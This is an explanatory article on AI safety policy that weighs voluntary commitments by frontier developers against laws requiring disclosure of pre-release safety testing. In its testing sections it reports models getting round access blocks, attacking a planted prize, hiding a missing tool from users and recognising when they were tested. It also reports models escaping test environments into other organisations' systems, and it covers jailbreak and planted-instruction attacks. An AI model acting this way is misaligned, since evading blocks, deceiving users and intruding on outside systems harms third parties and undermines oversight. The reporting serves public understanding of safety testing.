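# Voluntary AI safety commitments and mandatory disclosure of safety testing before frontier models are released

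## Safety testing before release, and who sees the results

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release, and many publish what they find. No law in force in the United States required them to publish it until January 2026. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a published safety report, which made a rather abstract policy question concrete. Can the public rely on companies' promises to test their models and report the results, or should the law require both? If the law does, is a published report enough?

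A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer can measure that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A model's abilities are harder to predict because they emerge from training and are not built in one at a time. Developers therefore have to test for dangerous abilities. Pre-release testing does this, and also checks the model's behaviour and safeguards, before outside users get access.

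### What testers look for

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient example of the process because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the set-up and score for many of the tests.

Some safety tests measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI asked Astra 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, which working scientists had drawn from their own unpublished practice. Astra scored 48.4%, above OpenAI's benchmark of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. Harder tests used unpublished experimental data. In one, Astra had to predict how well three little-known bat coronaviruses would enter cells, given the receptor proteins of 35 mammals. It scored 0.42, and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests, scored 0.45. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside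 experts, OpenAI had set 0.75 as a provisional sign of Critical, its top danger level.

Other developers include people in their tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with its Mythos 5.2 model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside could tell what number would have crossed it.

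Astra's cyberattack tests raised greater safety concerns than its biology tests. In the public benchmark ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and has to turn each into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that recall of training data had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had received and instead used a different one it recalled from its training data. OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

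Testers also check how a model behaves when nobody has asked it for anything dangerous. OpenAI gave both models office tasks and then blocked their progress, for instance with an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, the company set very hard hacking puzzles and planted a second prize, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, inside the testing equipment. Sol made a substantial attack on the planted prize in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warned against reading too much into Astra's result, because the test covered two planted services in one unusual setting. To test for deception, it removed the search tool that a task required and counted how often the model's final answer did not disclose that the tool was missing. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's.

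Safety testing also includes attacks on a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its training to refuse. OpenAI ran automated attackers that adjusted their approach over many turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt in the series. The security company Gray Swan instead planted instructions in material the model would read while working, such as a web page. Across 1,810 attacks, with up to 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan estimated an attack success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

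Safeguard tests also matter commercially, because who can use each version of a model depends on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Gray Swan's work is an example of third-party evaluation, meaning testing or review by a body outside the company that built the model. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes others, by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. Such work has to be done quickly, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to Astra's successor on October 26, 2026, and delivered its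 first findings four days later. In one test, which involves evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, it had found that the new test version refused only 2.1% of requests with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, whereas earlier versions had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a revised version that refused every request. SecureBio submitted its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio's summary was available to the public on December 2.

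Versions with the full set of safeguards had blocked the task throughout, so the gap was in a second line of defence. But SecureBio pointed out that attackers may get past the filters and that OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers.

Outside testers and developers agree on the terms of testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. METR took no payment and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to draw out the full abilities of the model it was testing, but kept control of its methods.

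### The standing policy and the report on one model

Developers set out how they will respond to test results in a safety framework, a standing policy on which risks the company tests for, what results count as too dangerous, and what it will then do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, and eleven described how they would protect a model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Nine stated conditions under which they would hold back a release, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development.

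OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main danger levels, High and Critical. As METR quotes it, a model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it is released. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whatever the company's plans for release. As a result, OpenAI tightened internal security around Astra and paused internal work that did not comply with the new rules.

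A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's published report on one model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 2026, the day it released the model, with chapters on training data, internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also placed Astra at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research itself. According to the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped in testing, and that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which is one of several reasons to doubt what such tests can show.

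The developer writes both the card and the framework, and can change either. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in the month of its release, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test. Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic review that covers several models together, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

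### Four duties that the debate often merges

Someone who says that AI companies "should have to do safety testing" may mean any of four legal duties: to test, to publish the results, to show the results to a government, or to wait for a government's permission before releasing a model. A law can impose one of these duties without the others.

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to release a frontier model, Heron, next Tuesday. The cyberattack tests are complete and the biology tests are half done. An outside tester has just reported that, with patient prompting, Heron will help with a dangerous laboratory task it should refuse.

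A duty to test would require Larkfield to finish the biology tests by Tuesday or postpone the launch, but not to disclose the results. Unless the law also specifies which results bar a release, Larkfield could record the tester's finding, leave the problem unfixed and launch on time.

Under a duty to publish, Larkfield's staff must prepare a document by Tuesday and decide how to describe the unfinished tests and the gap. If the law requires only an account of what the company did, Larkfield can comply by admitting that it did not complete the biology tests. It may well prefer to finish the tests rather than publish that admission, and people who favour disclosure count on this kind of pressure. But the pressure comes from customers, journalists and investors who read the document, and the law itself still allows Larkfield to release Heron on Tuesday. California's SB 53, in force since January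 2026, is mainly a law of this type.

If Larkfield must show its test results to a government, it sends them to an agency, perhaps along with access to Heron. The public may learn nothing, but the company can share material it could not responsibly publish, such as the exact prompts that got Heron to help. Officials may object to what they read, but a duty only to show them the results gives them no power to delay the launch.

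In practice, a government's objection or request can influence a model's release even if it has no formal power to block that release. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the US government in June 2026 and, at the government's request, began with a limited release.

Release approval means that a company may not release a model until a government body allows it. The months before Larkfield's release week would matter much more than the week itself, because the company would have had to apply early and could not count on releasing on Tuesday. The outside tester's report would also cause more trouble, because closing the gap means changing Heron, and the agency might then want tests of the changed version. (OpenAI gave SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven days before release.) Approval also requires a standard for how safe is safe enough, whereas under the other three duties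 Larkfield can make that judgement itself.

A disclosure law, as the term is generally used, requires developers to publish their safety practices and test results, report them to a government, or both. It does not set the level of safety they must reach or require approval before release.

The main positions in the debate differ over which of these duties should be law. Some people argue that voluntary commitments, which are public promises companies aren't legally required to make, are enough, and that none of the four duties needs to be compulsory. Others want the law to require disclosure, so that outsiders can see what a company tested and found, but leave the release decision to the company. A third group argues that disclosure alone is too weak, because a company can publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. They want the law to add binding safety standards, compulsory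 outside checks or release approval.

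## The case for voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments think that companies already have good reasons to test their models and publish the results, and that companies can adapt a promise to a new danger long before a legislature can pass a law about it. They rarely claim that testing is unnecessary. Companies have made five main sets of promises since 2023, which differ widely in how much a signer must disclose.

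### What companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, in areas such as biological and cyber risk. They also promised a public report, similar to a system card, on the safety evaluations and limitations of each significant new model, though they could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already released at the time, such as GPT-4. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially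 the same issues, and did not assign an outside body to check compliance.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further on dangerous test results. The first signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

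*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, repeats most of the 2023 list almost word for word and adds risk thresholds. Each company that signed agreed to decide in advance at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose that point, and assess how close its models were to it. If a company could not bring a risk back below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

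Signers promised to tell the public how they carried out these commitments, but they could withhold information that would increase risk, and commercial secrets whose release would harm the company out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detail with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but set no deadline tied to a model's release.

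Suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer with a half-tested model called Heron, had signed the Seoul commitments. It would already have published a threshold for how much help a model could give with dangerous laboratory work. If Heron crossed that threshold and Larkfield couldn't bring the risk back under it by Tuesday, the company would have committed to hold the model back. But Larkfield would have set the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself. Signers agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company can keep that promise by reporting that no outsiders are involved.

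Outside checks are the main addition in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which company heads signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, along with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of control:

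- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

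The accord's wording, as reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), includes no promise to publish test results or auditors' reports. Five of the six companies had promised more disclosure in 2023; the sixth, xAI, had not signed then. In 2026 the companies added someone to check their work, though the checker reports to the company's own board.

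Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball noted the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it. The agreement also had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on those reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

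The task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, is the nearest thing to a government checker. It told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But nobody has announced a penalty for missing the new deadlines. (Early government access to models comes under a separate executive order of June 2026.)

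Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026 (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, so an outside tester has little to hold a company to. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

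The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are more general still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organiser, drafted them. The signers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes ten principles, under which developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. LaCasse mentions no particular test, publication or inspector, and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

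### Speed, variety and borders

Defenders of voluntary commitments first argue that AI changes too quickly for legislation to keep up. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood with Trump and the executives as they spoke to reporters on September 29, said advancing technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in a report by the House's AI task force. The report had come out less than two years earlier, in December 2024. If Congress had turned it into law immediately, the law might already have needed replacing. But Johnson also blamed "elusive" consensus, which is a complaint about Congress that would apply to almost any bill.

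The Joint Commitment is decent evidence for the argument. Its clause on models that hack into systems responds to incidents that three signers had only recently disclosed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. The 2024 Seoul text contains nothing so specific. The company heads agreed on the new wording within weeks of the latest disclosure, though they needed two more months to agree on any dates.

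Looser rules also let companies try different methods. The Seoul signers may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the strength of its safeguards or by where it will be used. Testing also varies, from OpenAI's written questions about laboratory work to Anthropic's trials with teams of experts. If a 2024 statute had prescribed question-and-answer tests, Anthropic might have had less reason to develop its slower, more realistic trials. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need latitude to innovate in making models safe and secure, as well as more capable.

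This is a good argument against specifying the tests in law. It is a weaker argument against a law that lets each company choose its tests and only requires it to publish the results. But readers cannot easily compare two companies that measured different things.

Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in several countries more easily than statutes can. The sixteen original Seoul signers have their headquarters in six countries, so no single legislature governs them all, and a treaty among those countries would probably have taken years. This argument lends little support to the Joint Commitment, since all six of its signers are American companies that Congress could bind by law.

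Trump favors voluntary commitments partly because he thinks outsiders would struggle to inspect the models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. "They're very complex." That is true of an inspector without access or preparation, but outside groups such as METR and SecureBio have tested models, and Trump signed a document that relies on external auditors. He also fears that rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

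Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, in a post quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Others who welcomed the agreement were more guarded. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. The signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it.

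Most of the people who signed or praised the 2026 agreement defend voluntary commitments as the right tool for now. Critics doubt that the arrangement will be temporary. Soft law, meaning rules without legal force, "was never meant to be a permanent solution", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, which warns of a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability at the end. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is less dismissive of the agreement, but concludes that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Companies' record, which a later section examines, and their incentives both bear on whether they will keep their promises without such backing.

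### Why a silent company should lose business

"Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House. If customers prefer models they trust, a company with good test results will want to show them, and customers will wonder why another company shows none. Many people want reassurance. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

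Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed separately that sellers may reveal nearly everything they know about their products even when no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose ten firms sell models with safety levels from 1 to 10, one firm at each level. Each firm knows its own level. Buyers know the ten levels but not which firm has which, and they will pay more for a safer model. A firm can prove its level or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers value a silent firm's model at the average level of all the silent firms, and a firm discloses only if it gains by doing so.

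If every firm is silent, buyers value each one at 5.5. This overvalues firm 2 but undervalues firm 10 by 4.5 points, and firms 6 to 10 all do better by disclosing. Once they have, buyers know that any firm still silent is at level 5 or below, so they value the silent firms at 3, and firms 4 and 5 now want to disclose as well.

| Firms still silent | Value buyers put on a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
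|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

At the end only firm 1 is silent, so buyers can infer its exact level. The same reasoning holds for any number of firms, because in any group of silent firms at different levels, the best firm is above the group's average and gains by disclosing. Buyers and firms who can follow the argument will go straight to the outcome in the last row, without going through the earlier stages.

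If frontier AI worked like this, a disclosure law would add almost nothing. Companies with good results would publish them to win customers, companies with middling results would publish them to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and customers could infer bad results from a missing safety report.

### When buyers do not punish silence

The result depends on buyers noticing that a firm has said nothing and drawing the right conclusion. Suppose half the buyers ignore the silence and still value any silent firm at 5.5, while the other half reason correctly. A silent firm's value is now the average of the two views, and unravelling stops early. When firms 1 to 4 are silent, the buyers who reason correctly value each at 2.5, so the average is 4. Firm 4 therefore gains nothing by disclosing, and firms 1 to 3 are better off staying silent.

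*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested how people interpret silence. In each pair of volunteers, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so senders were in much the same position as the ten firms. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

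Senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and this benefited them because receivers who heard nothing guessed too high on average. Receivers became more sceptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round, but without that feedback they kept guessing too high when senders were silent.

The finding about feedback is a problem for the reputation argument. Customers rarely learn afterwards how dangerous a model was, because the harms that matter most here are rare and may never happen, so buyers of frontier models are more like the players who got no feedback. However, a laboratory game with small numbers is very different from the market for AI models, and a large business that buys AI may be more suspicious than a volunteer.

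*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), by Alan Mathios, also provides some evidence from salad dressing sales. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, while many of the fattier ones carried no label. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not already taken a missing label as a sign of high fat.

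Buyers also have to be able to verify what a firm discloses. If firm 2 can claim to be a 9, firm 9 gains nothing by telling the truth. Outside testers help, and the auditors in the Joint Commitment could help more if companies published the auditors' findings. But even an honest system card is hard to verify in the sense the theory requires, because the company usually chooses which tests to run and how to describe them.

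Disclosure must also place little burden on firms. If a firm loses the equivalent of one point by publishing, through staff time or secrets that rivals can use, firms 1, 2 and 3 all stay silent. Firm 3 would gain exactly one point by leaving the silent group, which would only offset that loss.

The theory also assumes that every firm knows its own level, which for a frontier model means that the developer has done the tests. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, considers sellers who can choose whether to test, and its conclusion favours voluntary disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and hidden a bad result, so the seller does best to test and publish. If the law makes sellers publish any results they have, "we did not test" becomes a believable excuse, and some sellers may choose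 not to test. People who want a duty to publish therefore have good reason to want a duty to test too.

The most serious difficulty is that the harm may not fall on the buyer. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts cares whether the model makes mistakes or leaks documents. It has much less commercial reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because almost all the victims would be other people. Even if the firm correctly took a missing biology report as bad news, it might still renew its subscription. The harm also fell on an outside company when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told reporters that developers were making unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

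Defenders can answer that companies also need to impress investors, staff and governments, who may take a wider view than customers. In a prospectus that leaked in September 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. But this disclosure was hardly voluntary, because American securities law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe its main risks.

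The audits under the Joint Commitment will be a small test of the reputation argument. The companies wrote that their four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they promised to show the auditors' findings only to their own boards. If reputation works as Grossman and Milgrom described, a company with a clean audit will publish it anyway, and the others will face pressure to do the same. Until the auditors have a deadline, though, a company that publishes nothing can say that its audit is still under way.

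## The case for requiring disclosure by law

People who want a disclosure law doubt that concern for reputation will make companies publish their safety test results. They argue that developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and that much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are not the developer's customers. A company that takes time to test and publishes bad results can therefore fall behind a rival that does neither. A legal minimum would stop the rival from gaining an advantage this way.

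### What only the developer knows

Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they cannot repeat many of the tests in a system card. For example, OpenAI ran some of GPT-6 Astra's biology tests on the "helpful-only" version, which ordinary customers cannot buy. Outsiders also cannot see the models a company keeps for internal use, the tests it abandoned, or the discussion in which it decided that a worrying result was acceptable.

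*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public in 2024. The average score was 47% for their models' risks, 31% for efforts to reduce those risks, and 15% for the models' effects in use. The leading companies now publish detailed system cards, but they do so by choice and could publish less next year.

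The California Report also describes two industries that knew about a danger and played it down. In 1954, American tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking, while research they funded privately confirmed it. The companies lobbied to keep the first compulsory warning, in 1966, to one line, which said that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Much of the evidence came out through lawsuits, which four companies settled with 52 states and territories in 1998. In the oil industry, a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980, the institute published a booklet that minimised the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

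Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. One important difference so far is that OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's own top danger level for cyberattacks, while no tobacco company would have made a similar announcement about cigarettes in 1954. But AI developers are in a similar position, because they learn about a danger first and earn money from the product that causes it. The tobacco case also shows the limits of disclosure. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, but the companies still confused the public for years.

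### People who never bought the model

A company that makes DNA to order may never use an OpenAI model, but it would want to know if a new one could help people evade its checks on dangerous orders. Web browser maintainers would likewise want to know if a model could attack browsers. Published test results let both prepare. But the developer earns nothing from their preparation, so a developer that publishes only what its customers want to read will tell these outsiders too little.

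The California Report contrasts AI with seat belts and cigarettes. Drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling up and smokers by quitting, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society once it is widely used. People cannot protect themselves from these effects by choosing products carefully, so they have to rely on governments, courts, journalists and researchers, all of whom need information. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that disclosure often be public, since governments have limited staff and outsiders are often the first to notice harm from a technology.

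People who are not a developer's customers cannot punish it by cancelling a subscription when they read an alarming report. Disclosure helps them only if they can protect themselves or if someone with power over the company also reads the report.

### How a careful company loses ground

Larkfield, the imaginary developer with the half-tested model, now has a rival called Dunmore. Each company can test fully and publish the results, or rush its model out and say nothing. The market is worth 12 points of profit. If both companies make the same choice, they get 6 each. If only one rushes, it gets 9 because it reaches the market first with no bad results to explain, and its rival gets 3. Rushing also makes accidents more likely, and accidents put customers off AI in general, so each company that rushes lowers both companies' profits by one point.

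Larkfield's profit comes first in each cell:

| | Dunmore publishes | Dunmore rushes and stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield publishes | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Larkfield rushes and stays silent | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Larkfield earns more by rushing, no matter what Dunmore does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if Dunmore publishes, and 4 instead of 2 if Dunmore rushes. Dunmore faces the same choice, so both companies rush and earn 4 each, though they would have earned 6 each if both had published. A promise to publish would not help much, because each company would gain 2 points by breaking it. The table also leaves out the harm that rushing does to everyone else.

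Now the law imposes a penalty of 3 points on any company that releases a model without publishing its test results:

| | Dunmore publishes | Dunmore rushes and stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield publishes | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Larkfield rushes and stays silent | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the law, each company does better by publishing, whatever the other does. It gets 6 points instead of 5 in one case, and 2 instead of 1 in the other. Both companies therefore publish, and each ends up two points better off than when both rushed. This gives a careful company a selfish reason to ask for a disclosure law, even though the law would bind it too.

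The penalty must exceed two points to have this effect, even after companies discount it by their chance of escaping it. A 10-point fine that a company expects to pay one time in ten counts as only one point, so both companies would keep rushing. This is a problem for California's SB 53, because legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Supporters have to hope that breaking the law would cost a company more in other ways, such as through lawsuits, nervous investors and business customers who avoid suppliers in legal trouble.

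Customers could also impose the whole penalty themselves. If Dunmore lost three points' worth of sales by staying silent, nobody would need a law, which is what defenders of voluntary commitments expect. Both sides accept the reasoning behind the table but disagree about how much a company would lose by staying silent.

The example treats testing and publishing as a single choice, but a real company can run a few quick tests and publish a thin report, which avoids the penalty and saves most of the time thorough testing would take. A disclosure law protects Larkfield from this only if readers can tell a thin report from a thorough one. Bommasani and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect that if companies must disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that cuts corners will stand out, leading to a "race to the top".

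### A company that asked for the law

Anthropic behaved much as the second table predicts. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) appeared in July, in the same week as Grok 4, and proposed a disclosure law that a state or Congress could adopt. The law would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each of these developers would publish a safety framework, certify that it was following the framework, and publish a system card when it released a model. It could redact details that would endanger the public or the model's security.

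The law would make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it follows its own safety policy, which could also help protect whistleblowers. Existing whistleblower laws often protect only employees who report a breach of the law, so an employee who revealed that a company had broken its own safety policy might have no protection. If lying about compliance were illegal, an employee who exposed the lie would be reporting a crime or civil violation, and the existing protections could apply.

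Anthropic wanted a law mainly because companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful. It did not want the government to prescribe the tests, since evaluation methods go out of date within months. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it added that without the bill, competition might push companies to cut back on safety work and publish less about it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. By its own account, the bill would formalise what it and several other companies already did, so Anthropic would have little to change, while rivals that published less would have to publish more. Anthropic also sells its models partly on their safety, and a law requiring every company to publish test results would let buyers compare its models with others. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly finds that much of SB 53 holds companies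 to a common standard and adds few new duties for the major ones.

None of this makes the argument wrong. A rival that publishes nothing can undercut the companies that already publish, so we should expect those companies to complain. But their support is poor evidence that the law would make them any safer. Anthropic also asked for provisions that SB 53 lacked, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. By June 2026 it had gone further, calling transparency alone "not sufficient" in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) and proposing compulsory independent evaluation and a way to block or deter the release of unsafe models.

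### Acting before the evidence is in

The competitive argument assumes we already know the careful company is doing something useful. The California Report's "trust but verify" approach leaves more room for doubt about that. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The final version came out in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

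Bommasani and colleagues address what an international scientific review called the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may make useless rules, while one that waits for proof may act only after the harm has happened. The history of the internet shows the danger of waiting. Researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s, when the network was small. In 1988 a student's program, written to count the machines on the internet, spread out of his control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Even then the weaknesses remained, because so much had already been built on top of them.

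Requiring disclosure is an attempt to act early without guessing which safety rules will work. The government lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to publish those practices and what they find. It then tries to verify the companies' claims through outside testers, protected whistleblowers and reports of incidents after release. Legislators use what they learn to decide whether to write stricter rules. For example, if company reports showed that every company tested for biological risks but hardly any tested models before internal use, legislators would know to examine internal use next. If incident reports showed one kind of safeguard failing repeatedly, they could require a better one.

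Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California Report, also led the writing of a sequel for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Trust but Verify*, by Marta Ziosi, Singer and eleven colleagues, came out in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect. By then, some risks that were hypothetical in 2025 had become real. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the dilemma still holds, because AI is changing so quickly that a premature rule could entrench a bad policy. They call SB 53 a critical first step, and want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

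Three contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI. Another writer joined the California office that receives incident reports. The Carnegie report says that all three did their work on it before they moved. OpenAI makes much the same argument in its blueprint for a federal law, saying that transparency helps to ensure that evidence informs policy.

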